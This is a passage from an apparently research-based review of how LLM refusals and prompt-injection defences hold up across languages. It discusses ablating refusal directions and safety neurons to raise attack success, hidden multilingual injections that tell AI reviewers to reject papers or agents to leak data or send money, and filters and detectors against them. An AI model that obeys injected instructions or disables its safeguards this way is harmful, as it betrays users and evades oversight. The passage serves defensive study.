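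A harmfulness signal comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and a refusal signal comes from comparing requests the model refused with requests it answered. In English the two comparisons are nearly the same, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives evidence that the harm and refusal signals are nevertheless distinct. The harm signal is read at the last token of the request, and the refusal signal at the markers that close the user's turn. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how it interpreted the instruction. A LessWrong post of the same name adds that a model may interpret a request as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026)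 builds on this distinction with a training method that couples the two directions to make models more robust against jailbreaks in general.

Multilingual studies use the labels less carefully. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, and Oppong and colleagues subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and call the result a refusal direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* uses nearly the same calculation but calls the result a harmfulness direction. So some of the disagreement over which signal fails is only about names.

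Reading the harm signal at the end of a request can also be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the scores depended largely on which token came last, so a supposed harm direction may partly track how the sentences end.

### A shared refusal mechanism

Wang and colleagues found that models largely share one refusal mechanism across languages, which may help explain how safety training in English can carry over to a language like Thai. They computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it from several open models while testing them on harmful requests in 14 languages. Refusals fell sharply in every language where they had been reliable. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the harmful requests in Yoruba,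 and removing the English direction raised this to 87%.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) objected that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 tested, and repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The refusal mechanism therefore works in Tajik when a researcher triggers it, but harmful requests in Tajik seldom trigger it.

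Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no useful effect in either language. Ivanova concludes that they are too weak or noisy to control refusals in any language, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so it must have captured some of the shared mechanism.

Two studies by overlapping teams in Nanjing looked for the same mechanism in individual neurons, here meaning very small components of a layer. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. Switching these off raised the average attack success rate from 16% to 41% for Qwen3 8B and from 30% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

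They also found that languages sharing fewer of these neurons with English had weaker refusals. They argue that other languages have no defences of their own and rely on the English ones. However, when they switched off only the shared neurons, attack success outside English rose much less, from 18% to 28% for Qwen and from 34% to 41% for Llama. Neurons that a language does not share with English could therefore also contribute substantially to its refusals.

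Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, kept only the neurons shared by six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), without giving English a special role. This "kernel" was about 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3 8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching it off raised average attack success from 16% to 69% for Qwen and from 27% to 72% for Llama. Copying the kernel's typical activity during English and Chinese refusals into other languages lowered attack success only from 20% to 12% for Qwen and from 36% to 31% for Llama.

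These experiments show that refusals in different languages use shared components, as the usual explanation requires. But they tested only finished models, without comparing the same models before and after safety training, so they do not show that safety examples created those components.

### Present, weak or missing

If different languages share the same refusal mechanism, the failure must occur somewhere between the request and the refusal. Four studies from 2026 locate it at different points, but they also tested different languages.

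| Study | Languages with the least text | Harm signal in those languages |
|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Safety Failures* | Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili, Yoruba | Readable, but scores shifted downwards |
| Oppong and colleagues | Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Twi | Under 10% of the English signal in 11 of 12 pairings |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Guaraní, Javanese, Scottish Gaelic, Yoruba, Zulu | Weak, and close to absent in some |
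| Ivanova | Bashkir, Tajik | Harmful and harmless requests poorly separated |

*Low-Resource Safety Failures* gives the strongest evidence that models can detect harmful requests without refusing them. It takes a direction from ten high-resource languages and measures how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rate was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance for all of them, yet the model often failed to refuse in the same languages. Requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, like the Swahili requests in the invented example, and researchers had to add more of the direction to restore refusals.

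Oppong and colleagues measure how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests survives in another language. If r is the arrow from the harmless to the harmful average before any scaling, the retained share is

(r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100.

In the invented example, this is 60% for Swahili and zero for Zulu. In the real results, Swahili kept 27% in Llama, while the other 11 model-language pairs ranged from −7% to 9%. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave much the same results as literal translations, so cultural differences do not explain the loss.

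A model may still detect harm when the retained share is low. In the invented example, if every harmful Hausa request scored 1.5 and every harmless one scored 1.0, Hausa would keep only 10% of the English difference, yet the score would separate the two groups perfectly. The retained share also seems to track understanding poorly. Qwen2.5 kept more of the signal in Twi than in Hausa, Swahili or Amharic, although it was the model that switched into other languages when prompted in Twi.

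This reconciles only some of the figures. Six of the 12 retained shares are negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Three of those six involve Amharic or Swahili in Llama or Qwen2.5, where *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that harmful requests scored clearly higher. The models came from the same families and were about the same size, so the disagreement more likely comes from the methods. Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported results from layer 16 of every model, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures* pooled ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction affected refusals most. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suspect that the way tokenisers break up Amharic distorted the results for that language.

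Ifebi and colleagues accept both explanations, but for different languages. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still detect harm from the activations, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance in the later layers. In Guaraní, the harmful and harmless requests barely formed separate groups.

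They also measured the angle between the features that signalled harm in English and those that did so in other languages. An angle of 90 degrees would mean that the features had nothing in common. The angle was between 40 and 65 degrees even for languages with plenty of text, and close to 90 for those with the least. However, a classifier trained on 770 prompts, each represented by thousands of numbers, can often separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in several ways, so a wide angle may partly reflect which way it happened to find.

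The conflicting results for Yoruba are more informative, because both Ifebi and colleagues and *Low-Resource Safety Failures* tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless twin of the same structure and length, changing only the harmful words. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* took its harmless requests from a general collection of instructions, which also differ from the harmful ones in topic and style. A model could separate those two groups in Yoruba by recognising a few words about crime. Separating the twins is harder because only the harmful words differ, and machine translation could also have blurred that difference. "The model registers the harm" may therefore mean only that the model detects the general subject of a request.

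Models also fail for different reasons. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* tested a system that classified each request and added the direction to those it judged harmful. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen answered, the classifier had labelled 68% correctly, but Qwen answered them even with the direction added. Ifebi and colleagues report no case in which the refusal mechanism failed after receiving a strong enough harm signal, but Qwen's behaviour suggests that a stronger signal is not always enough.

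In all of these studies, the English refusal mechanism is intact, but requests in low-resource languages activate it too weakly. The studies disagree about how much of the request the model has understood by that point, and the answer seems to depend on the language. Llama may well detect harm in Swahili requests without refusing them, but this explanation is doubtful for Zulu and Guaraní.

### Adjusting the signal without retraining

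The competing explanations predict different results when developers try to fix the problem. If a model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a language, a small adjustment should restore its refusals. Otherwise, the adjustment should have little effect or make the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures* describes such an adjustment, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to set the classifier's threshold. Across three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. Because so few examples could not have taught a model a new language, the models must already have contained some usable information about harm.

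Results varied widely around these averages. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B refused 87% of harmful requests, up from 44%, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused only 32% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Scores on the general ability test did not fall, but the models had already scored little better than guessing on it, so their scores had little room to drop.

### Self-distillation

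Qin and colleagues retrained models on their own behaviour in English, so nobody had to write example answers in any language. Two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, receive a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. Only the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then makes the student's probabilities for each next token more like the teacher's, with extra weight where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees.

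The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and included no Swahili or Javanese. The table compares self-distillation on the teacher's answers with ordinary fine-tuning on prepared safe answers. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates and the last two are scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, all as percentages.

| Model and training | Swahili | Javanese | All ten languages | Knowledge | Mathematics |
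|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untreated | 94.9 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning | 96.2 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 63.8 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, untreated | 69.5 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 50.8 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | 6.0 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 46.6 | 55.9 |

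Ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen3 almost unchanged in Swahili and made it worse in Javanese, although its average improved. It helped Llama more, but Llama's knowledge score fell below chance, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Adding more examples of refusals is evidently not enough to make refusals carry over to new languages.

Llama's result with self-distillation is the best evidence that a model can understand a language and still fail to refuse in it. The method taught Llama no Swahili, yet the success rate of Swahili attacks fell from 70% to 6%, so Llama must have understood the requests well enough to connect them with its English refusals. The teacher was also given the English request and a reasoning instruction, and both helped. In a variant that trained on the student's own answers, the average attack success rate was 2% when the teacher had both and 7% or 8% when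 it had only one.

Qwen3's 64% in Swahili is less of a failure than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from invalid answers rather than unsafe ones. Qin and colleagues report that the retrained model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili, a problem that better safety training would not fix.

### Training at the layer of shared meaning

Yang and colleagues designed LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment) around the middle layers, where translations of the same request lie close together. They measure how tightly the activations at each layer l group by meaning and by language, and choose the layer with the largest difference:

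S_meaning(l) − S_language(l).

A small classifier is trained to recognise malicious requests from the activations at that layer. The researchers then retrain the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. As in their tests of the six standard methods, the safety data were only in English, Chinese and Korean.

LASA's use of the middle layer helped most where ordinary safety training had transferred worst. In Swahili, LASA cut attack success for Qwen2.5 7B from 56% to 13%, while the other methods left it at 44% or more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 46% to 8%. On a second set of harmful requests, the Swahili rates fell from 86% to 25% for Qwen and from 58% to 16% for Llama. In Bengali, LASA reduced Llama's rate on the second set from 65% to 17%, but two of the standard methods did slightly better, reaching 15%.

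When Yang and colleagues put Llama's classifier at the last layer, where activations group by language again, average attack success was 8%, compared with about 3% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for the best standard method. This supports the idea that safety training transfers poorly when the model learns it in a form specific to one language. LASA also kept average attack success at about 4% in Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Scores for general ability mostly held steady or rose, and none fell by more than two points.

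LASA's success with Qwen2.5 also suggests that the model had usable information about harm in Swahili, although Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili kept none of the English signal in a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size. LASA's classifier had seen no Swahili, so it could hardly have helped so much without that information. The information was probably in a different layer, or did not lie along the single direction that Oppong and colleagues measured.

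### Training only the shared neurons

Xie and colleagues also used their kernel for retraining. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. They restricted the addition to changing only the outputs of the kernel neurons. The training data paired harmful requests in several languages with safe answers. The table compares this method with unrestricted LoRA and with an equally small set of neurons chosen from English alone. It averages attack success over the evaluated languages.

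| Model and training | Attack success | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untreated | 16.4 | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, unrestricted | 5.5 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, English neurons | 8.3 | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, kernel | 7.5 | 72.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untreated | 26.5 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unrestricted | 4.7 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English neurons | 6.8 | 67.1 | 43.9 |
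| Llama 3.1 8B, kernel | 5.3 | 67.0 | 46.1 |

Unrestricted training made both models slightly safer than kernel training did, but it lowered their mathematics scores by about nine to twelve points. The kernel's main benefit is preserving other abilities. It is weaker as a test of the explanation, because training the English neurons reduced attack success nearly as much. The earlier method from *Who Transfers Safety?*, which also trains English safety neurons, matched the kernel on Llama in a four-language comparison, where average attack success was 4.4% for both.

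The gains extended to five languages that the researchers had not used to find the kernel: Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian. Average attack success across these languages fell from 14% to 9% for Qwen3 and from 19% to 5% for Llama. In Javanese, the only low-resource language of the five, attack success fell from 15% to 11% for Qwen3 and to 5% for Llama.

A model also becomes less useful if it refuses harmless questions, and knowledge and mathematics tests can miss this because they contain hardly any questions that an overcautious model would refuse. A retrained model could keep its scores on both and still refuse to answer a student who asks in Javanese about the 1965–66 killings in Indonesia. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* provides better evidence on this point for its own adjustment, because it counted refusals of harmless requests in every language where it applied the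 adjustment.

None of the results for self-distillation, LASA or the kernel cover Zulu, Guaraní, Hausa or Twi. If a model can barely tell a harmful request from a closely matched harmless one in Guaraní, these methods may have nothing to connect to its English refusals. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier recognised harm in Swahili more accurately in Qwen2.5 models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test, with smaller gains once the model knew the language fairly well. For the languages with the least text, models may need to learn more of the language before any safety training can transfer.

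## Injected instructions written in other languages

The job candidate with the white line in the CV could have written it in Swahili. The line is an instruction to approve an application, which is part of the system's job, so there is no reason for a model to refuse it in any language. The candidate would therefore not benefit from several models refusing harmful requests less reliably in Swahili.

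Many injected instructions do not appear harmful. The prompts Lin found in manuscripts were requests for favourable reviews, and the October invoices contained an instruction for an agent to forward an email. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* that an injection can direct an agent's actions without appearing harmful. Weak refusals in a language therefore do little to predict whether an injection in that language will succeed. Success depends more on whether the filter recognises injections in the language and how well the model follows instructions in it.

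These two factors can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a filter misses 10% of English injections and 50% of Swahili ones, and the model follows 60% of the English ones that get through but only 10% of the Swahili ones. With these invented numbers, the success rates are

English: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%
Swahili: 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%.

If the model's Swahili improved until it followed 40% of the instructions, the Swahili rate would rise to 20% with the same filter.

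Refusal can still matter when an injection asks for something plainly harmful, such as sending out a passport number. Companies also train models to ignore commands embedded in documents, and this training might carry over to other languages as poorly as refusals do. Counting refusals of harmful requests wouldn't measure that separate weakness.

### One instruction in four languages

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, varied only the language of the hidden text. They took 484 papers accepted by ICML and added white text to the bottom of the first page, either in English or machine-translated into Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. The text told the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. They then gave the first 6,000 characters of each paper to Llama 3 and asked for a score out of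 ten and a verdict.

| Language | Average change in score | Harsher verdict | Acceptance became strong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that Llama followed instructions less reliably in Arabic. If so, its weakness in the language protected it.

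Extraction may also have garbled the Arabic text. A PDF extractor can return right-to-left text in the wrong order, or joined letters as unusual characters, and the study does not report a check for this. The injected text probably reached the model in some form, because the verdict changed for 37% of the papers even though the researchers had set Llama to give the same answer to the same input. But the changes went in both directions almost equally often, and garbled letters could cause that as easily as a readable instruction could. The study also tested only one model.

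### Two models that judge search results

Search companies can use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, added instructions in eight languages to such passages. The table shows the false-positive rate, which reflects how often a model rated a passage as more relevant than human judges did.

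| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives rates of 19% and 23% for passages with no instruction, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences show that the model matters as much as the language. The Arabic instruction hardly affected GPT-OSS but nearly doubled Qwen's error rate, and Qwen was more susceptible to Russian than to English. Swahili was among the least effective languages against both models, although earlier studies found it to be one of the languages with the weakest refusals.

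Vo and colleagues also tried a filter called PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text before the judge reads the passage. With the filter, the rates for all the languages except English fell to 19% or 20% for GPT-OSS and 28% or 29% for Qwen. The rates for English were slightly higher, at 25% and 30%, so the filter had no obvious weakness in other languages. A list of suspicious words would be weaker in any language it didn't cover, and Vo and colleagues consider it impractical to maintain one in every language.

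The researchers also added the search query's words to passages without adding an instruction. This raised the false-positive rate in every language, to between 25% and 31% for GPT-OSS and between 30% and 38% for Qwen. The language may have made less difference because these words, like the hidden skill lists in résumés, can work without the model obeying a command.

### Refusals and injections in the same agents

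Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two unnamed models as agents in English and eight other languages. Model A was a larger, closed model and Model B a smaller, open one.

In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38 others, the user's request was harmless, but material the agent read during the task contained instructions to leak private data or send money. The agent failed these tasks if it carried out any part of the injected instructions or refused the user's request. The table gives pass rates for the languages with results for both kinds of task. The Chinese and Swahili figures combine separate results for fraud and data leaks.

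| Language | Model A, harmful request | Model A, injection | Model B, harmful request | Model B, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 66% | 33% | 8% |
| Hindi | 41% | 61% | 31% | 11% |
| Japanese | 44% | 58% | 27% | 13% |
| Chinese | 31% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| Swahili | 33% | 79% | 13% | 32% |
| Telugu | 22% | 53% | 19% | 5% |

In Swahili, both models refused fewer harmful requests than in English but resisted injections better. Model B refused fewer harmful requests in all five other languages, yet it resisted injections better in four of them. In Chinese, Model A did worse than in English on both measures. How often an agent refuses harmful requests in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well it will resist injections in that language.

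The team that tested Farsi found a similar split, with both models doing better against injections in Farsi than in English. Because many tool calls failed in Farsi, the team suspects that the models were less able to follow the injected instructions, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Model A also did better in French than in English on injections meant to leak data, passing 92% of tasks compared with 84%. The French team reads this as a sign of better detection, but the difference is only two tasks out of 25. The Korean team reports that neither model successfully refused any of the injection tasks, although an agent could also pass by ignoring the injected instruction.

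These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the injection's language, because the teams also translated the user's request and parts of the tools. Each percentage for injections comes from a single run of 38 tasks, so one task changes it by almost three percentage points.

Tool failures distort the results further. When a tool broke and nobody could judge the agent's behaviour, the task still counted in the total, which lowered the pass rate. A broken tool can also stop an agent from reaching or carrying out an injected instruction, making it look more careful than it is. The Australian team found tool failures in several of the injection tasks run in Chinese.

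The effect was large on harmless tasks with no injection. The Australian team judged that Model B passed 48% of these tasks in Chinese but only 12% in English, mainly because its tool calls failed in English. The Japanese team put the English figure at 28%, so the annotators' judgements also affected the results.

### When only some of the text changes language

An attacker can write in a different language from the user or the document. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated users' requests into 11 languages and left the agent's tools and documents in English. Attacks on an agent running on GPT-5 mini succeeded 32.7% of the time when the request was in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. Translating the requests back into English before giving them to the agent lowered the average to 40.4%.

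This seems to contradict the Farsi explanation, but the weakness may be the same. If the attack stayed in English, an agent that understood the user's request less well had to weigh that request against a command it understood well. The paper is unclear about whether the attack did stay in English. It states that the translators preserved the attack text exactly, but later attributes the unsafe behaviour to direct translations of English jailbreaks.

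Other results in the same paper support the idea that agents lose track of requests in other languages. A research agent that searched the web and read documents answered 47.4% of a set of difficult questions correctly in English, but only 35.8% on average in the other languages. Hofman and colleagues examined tasks that the agent had solved only in English and found that its first plan was usually closer to the request in English than in the other languages. Agents working mostly with code or mathematical notation performed almost as well in other languages as in English, because most of what they read stayed the same across languages.

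The most dangerous injection for someone who uses an agent in Hindi may be in English. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that English instructions often still worked on recent models when the surrounding document was in another language.

Google translated English injections into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. The injections told an undefended Gemini 2.0 to email out the user's passport number, so refusals could have affected the results. Even so, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that translation made 74% of the injections less successful, especially those that had worked best in English. Some of the weaker ones worked better after translation, most of all in Chinese.

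This doesn't establish that Gemini followed instructions less well in those languages. An automated search had tuned the wording against Gemini in English, and translation loses much of that tuning. An injection that usually fails also has more room to improve than one that succeeds nearly every time. Google describes the test as a baseline rather than a systematic study.

An attacker who doesn't know which model or filter will process a page can repeat the same command in several languages, as the fake advertisement for military glasses in Unit 42's catalogue did. Only one version has to get past the filter and be clear to the model, although the repetition also gives a multilingual filter more chances to detect the command.

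### Detecting injections in English and Bangla

Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built a detector for injected instructions in English and Bangla (Bengali). They generated emails, tables, code and other texts with and without injected instructions, using machine translation for the Bangla versions. The detector combines a small language model with a simpler program that looks for strings of characters that suggest an injection. They tested it on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

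The best version scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.951 × 0.892 / (0.951 + 0.892) ≈ 0.92.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the comparison detectors flagged every text, harmless or not, and still scored 0.83. It could do so because about 71% of the test texts contained attacks. The best version missed 11% of the attacks. Judging by its published scores, it also flagged about 11% of the harmless texts, which would produce many false alarms in an ordinary inbox.

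Another measure, AUROC, exposes a detector that flags everything. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless texts flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen text with an injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

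AUROC = P(injected score > clean score) + ½ P(equal scores).

If two injected texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the injected text scores higher in three of the four pairs that match an injected text with a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The detector that flagged everything got 0.52, while the best version of MIPIAD by this measure got 0.94.

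Muhtadi and Tazwar then tested how much the detector protected seven models. When the detector flagged a text, the system added a warning to the model's instructions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, first on average and then for the model with the largest reduction in both languages.

| Model and language | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average, English | 31.1% | 21.2% |
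| Average, Bangla | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English | 41.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Bangla | 45.0% | 32.7% |

Without the detector, attacks were somewhat less successful in Bangla on average, although three of the seven models were more vulnerable in Bangla. BanglaLLaMA, a model adapted for Bangla, followed 41% of the English injections and 26% of the Bangla ones. The detector helped more in English, so the average gap between the languages almost disappeared, but for Qwen3.5-9B a small difference became a threefold one.

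These results fit the two-factor account well, but all the attacks came from templates and a translation program. An instruction written by a Bangla speaker might be easier for the models to process and harder for the detector to recognize.

### A signal that carries over to Chinese

Dong and colleagues looked for injections in a model's internal activity instead of in the text. They ran agents through simulated office and banking tasks and recorded the activations just before each reply. They then trained a probe on these activations to detect whether the latest material the agent had read contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. Like the harm directions in the refusal studies, the probe turns the activations into a single score.

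There is also a Chinese copy of the tasks for Qwen3 8B. The table gives AUROC on attacks, instructions and task settings that were not in the probe's training data.

| Probe trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on English performed nearly as well on Chinese. However, transfer from English to Chinese was less stable across the model's layers than transfer from Chinese to English, so the result depends partly on which layer is used.

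AUROC compares Chinese texts only with other Chinese texts, so it would stay high even if every Chinese score were lower than the English ones. An alarm threshold set on English could then miss many Chinese injections. Harmful requests in some low-resource languages escaped refusal in much the same way.

Chinese is also an easy case, because Qwen models come from a Chinese company and were trained on plenty of Chinese text. The result is encouraging for other languages that a model knows well, but it provides little evidence about Swahili or Bangla. Detecting an injection also doesn't ensure that the model resists it, since Dong and colleagues found that models often obeyed injected instructions even when their activations contained a strong signal of the attack.

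### Benchmarks in English

Developers who want to test for injections in a language other than English often have no benchmark to use. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October with 56 handwritten attacks on agents, is entirely in English, including the tasks and the instructions for the models that grade the results. The paper states that it did not measure how injections work across languages. Dong and colleagues had to build their own Chinese version of an English benchmark, and Muhtadi and Tazwar report that nobody had tested any of the earlier defences they reviewed on Bangla.

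In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 trials in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. The researchers warn that these numbers are too small to support any comparison between the languages, so they don't establish that Tamil protects a model or that adding English removes the protection.

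## Defences against hidden instructions, and what they cost

A company that screens CVs with a language model can defend against hidden instructions when the file arrives, when software extracts the text, when the model reads it, or when the model tries to act. The earlier defences each deal with particular ways of hiding text, while the later ones apply to any unwanted instruction, visible or hidden.

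### Filtering invisible characters

The simplest defence is to delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model. The Amazon Web Services guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* includes sample code that does this for tag characters, by checking each code point and removing any in the tag block.

In Java, deleting tag characters once may not be enough. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and a tag character takes up two. If a complete tag character sits between a stray first half and a stray second half, deleting it joins the stray halves into a new tag character. AWS's Java code therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and it also removes stray halves. The Python version needs only one pass because Python doesn't combine the halves, but the code still removes them because many models can reassemble them.

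The Java code also deletes some rare Chinese characters and the symbols of SignWriting, a script for sign languages, which AWS doesn't mention. This happens because the code looks for stray halves of surrogate pairs by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, and those of these characters match.

AWS's filter does not remove zero-width characters or variation selectors, and it has no effect on white text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a cleaner for zero-width characters, though on detectors of AI-written text. Inserted characters made one detector misclassify human writing as AI-written 98.5% of the time. Cleaning cut that to 1% and restored 97% of the documents exactly.

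More thorough cleaning can increase false accusations. The same study reversed swaps of look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic а for a Latin a. A short table of 47 pairs reversed 62% of the swaps and caused no new false accusations. Unicode's full list reversed 98%, but four of the nine programs then wrongly flagged more unaltered human writing.

### What deletion does to ordinary writing

AWS acknowledges that its filter turns some flags, such as England's, into plain black flags, and considers this unimportant for most businesses. Deleting every invisible character would do much more damage. The woman astronaut emoji is a woman and a rocket linked by a zero-width joiner, and without the joiner they appear as two separate emoji. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner separates a prefix from its verb without splitting the word, and deleting it produces a spelling mistake.

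Several South Asian scripts use these characters to control how consonants combine. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026) describes digitised Sanskrit texts that contain them in words such as *sāṅkhya*. The project deletes them so that words match its dictionary, but this also discards the spelling choices of whoever typed the text.

A system can avoid this damage by raising an alert about a text instead of changing it. Cisco suggests an alert for texts with more than ten tag characters. The England flag emoji contains six, so a text with one of these flags would pass, but a text with two would set off the alert. A rule that ignored tag characters inside valid flag emoji would prevent this false alarm.

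*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with a cleaned copy, raising an alert if they differ in risky ways, and logging which characters the cleaner removed. This preserves the evidence, but someone has to deal with the alerts. AWS offers a service that blocks the whole message, and advises companies to test it on their usual traffic first. Blocking a legitimate email because it contains a Welsh flag emoji is a bigger problem than removing the flag.

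### Comparing the file with the page

Murray's program, PhantomLint, looks for white text by comparing the text in the file with a picture of the page. To save time, it first searches for passages close in meaning to ten phrases, such as a request for a positive review, and runs character recognition only where it finds such a passage.

Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025. It raised three alarms, all false, which is a false-positive rate of 0.092%. These occurred because character recognition failed on non-English letters in two papers and on deliberately tiny print in the third. Conference organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or PhantomLint missed them.

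The program also found the hidden instructions in all 113 documents that Murray had collected online, and flagged none of six with visible instructions. But he had found these documents by searching for phrases much like those on the program's list, so the result is weak evidence about other wordings. A hidden list of skills, or the extra algebra problem in Howard's quiz, would probably not resemble any of the ten phrases, so the program would not compare it with the page.

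Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. That is practical for a conference but slow for an assistant that has to answer while the user waits.

A program that compared every word would catch the skills and the algebra problem, but it would also flag a lot of accessibility text. Many websites, including Saxton's, begin with a link for skipping to the main content. Designers usually hide this link until a visitor reaches it with the keyboard, so its words are in the source but not in the picture. The program would also flag image descriptions and labels for screen readers. If a company deleted everything the program flagged, its model would lose descriptions that blind visitors rely on.

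Scanned documents cause less trouble because their invisible text layer normally repeats the words in the picture. The layer therefore passes a comparison with the picture, but a rule against invisible text would reject it.

### Keeping clues about the source

A system can keep hidden text and give the model some clues to where the text came from, instead of deleting it. In the web experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed fewer injected instructions when they received the page's markup, but the longer input caused more errors.

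*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from retrieved pages, includes a mode that limits answers to quoted passages with citations. A reader can look for the quotation on the page and be suspicious if it's missing. This doesn't help a reader who never checks, and it doesn't show which passages the model ignored because of a hidden instruction.

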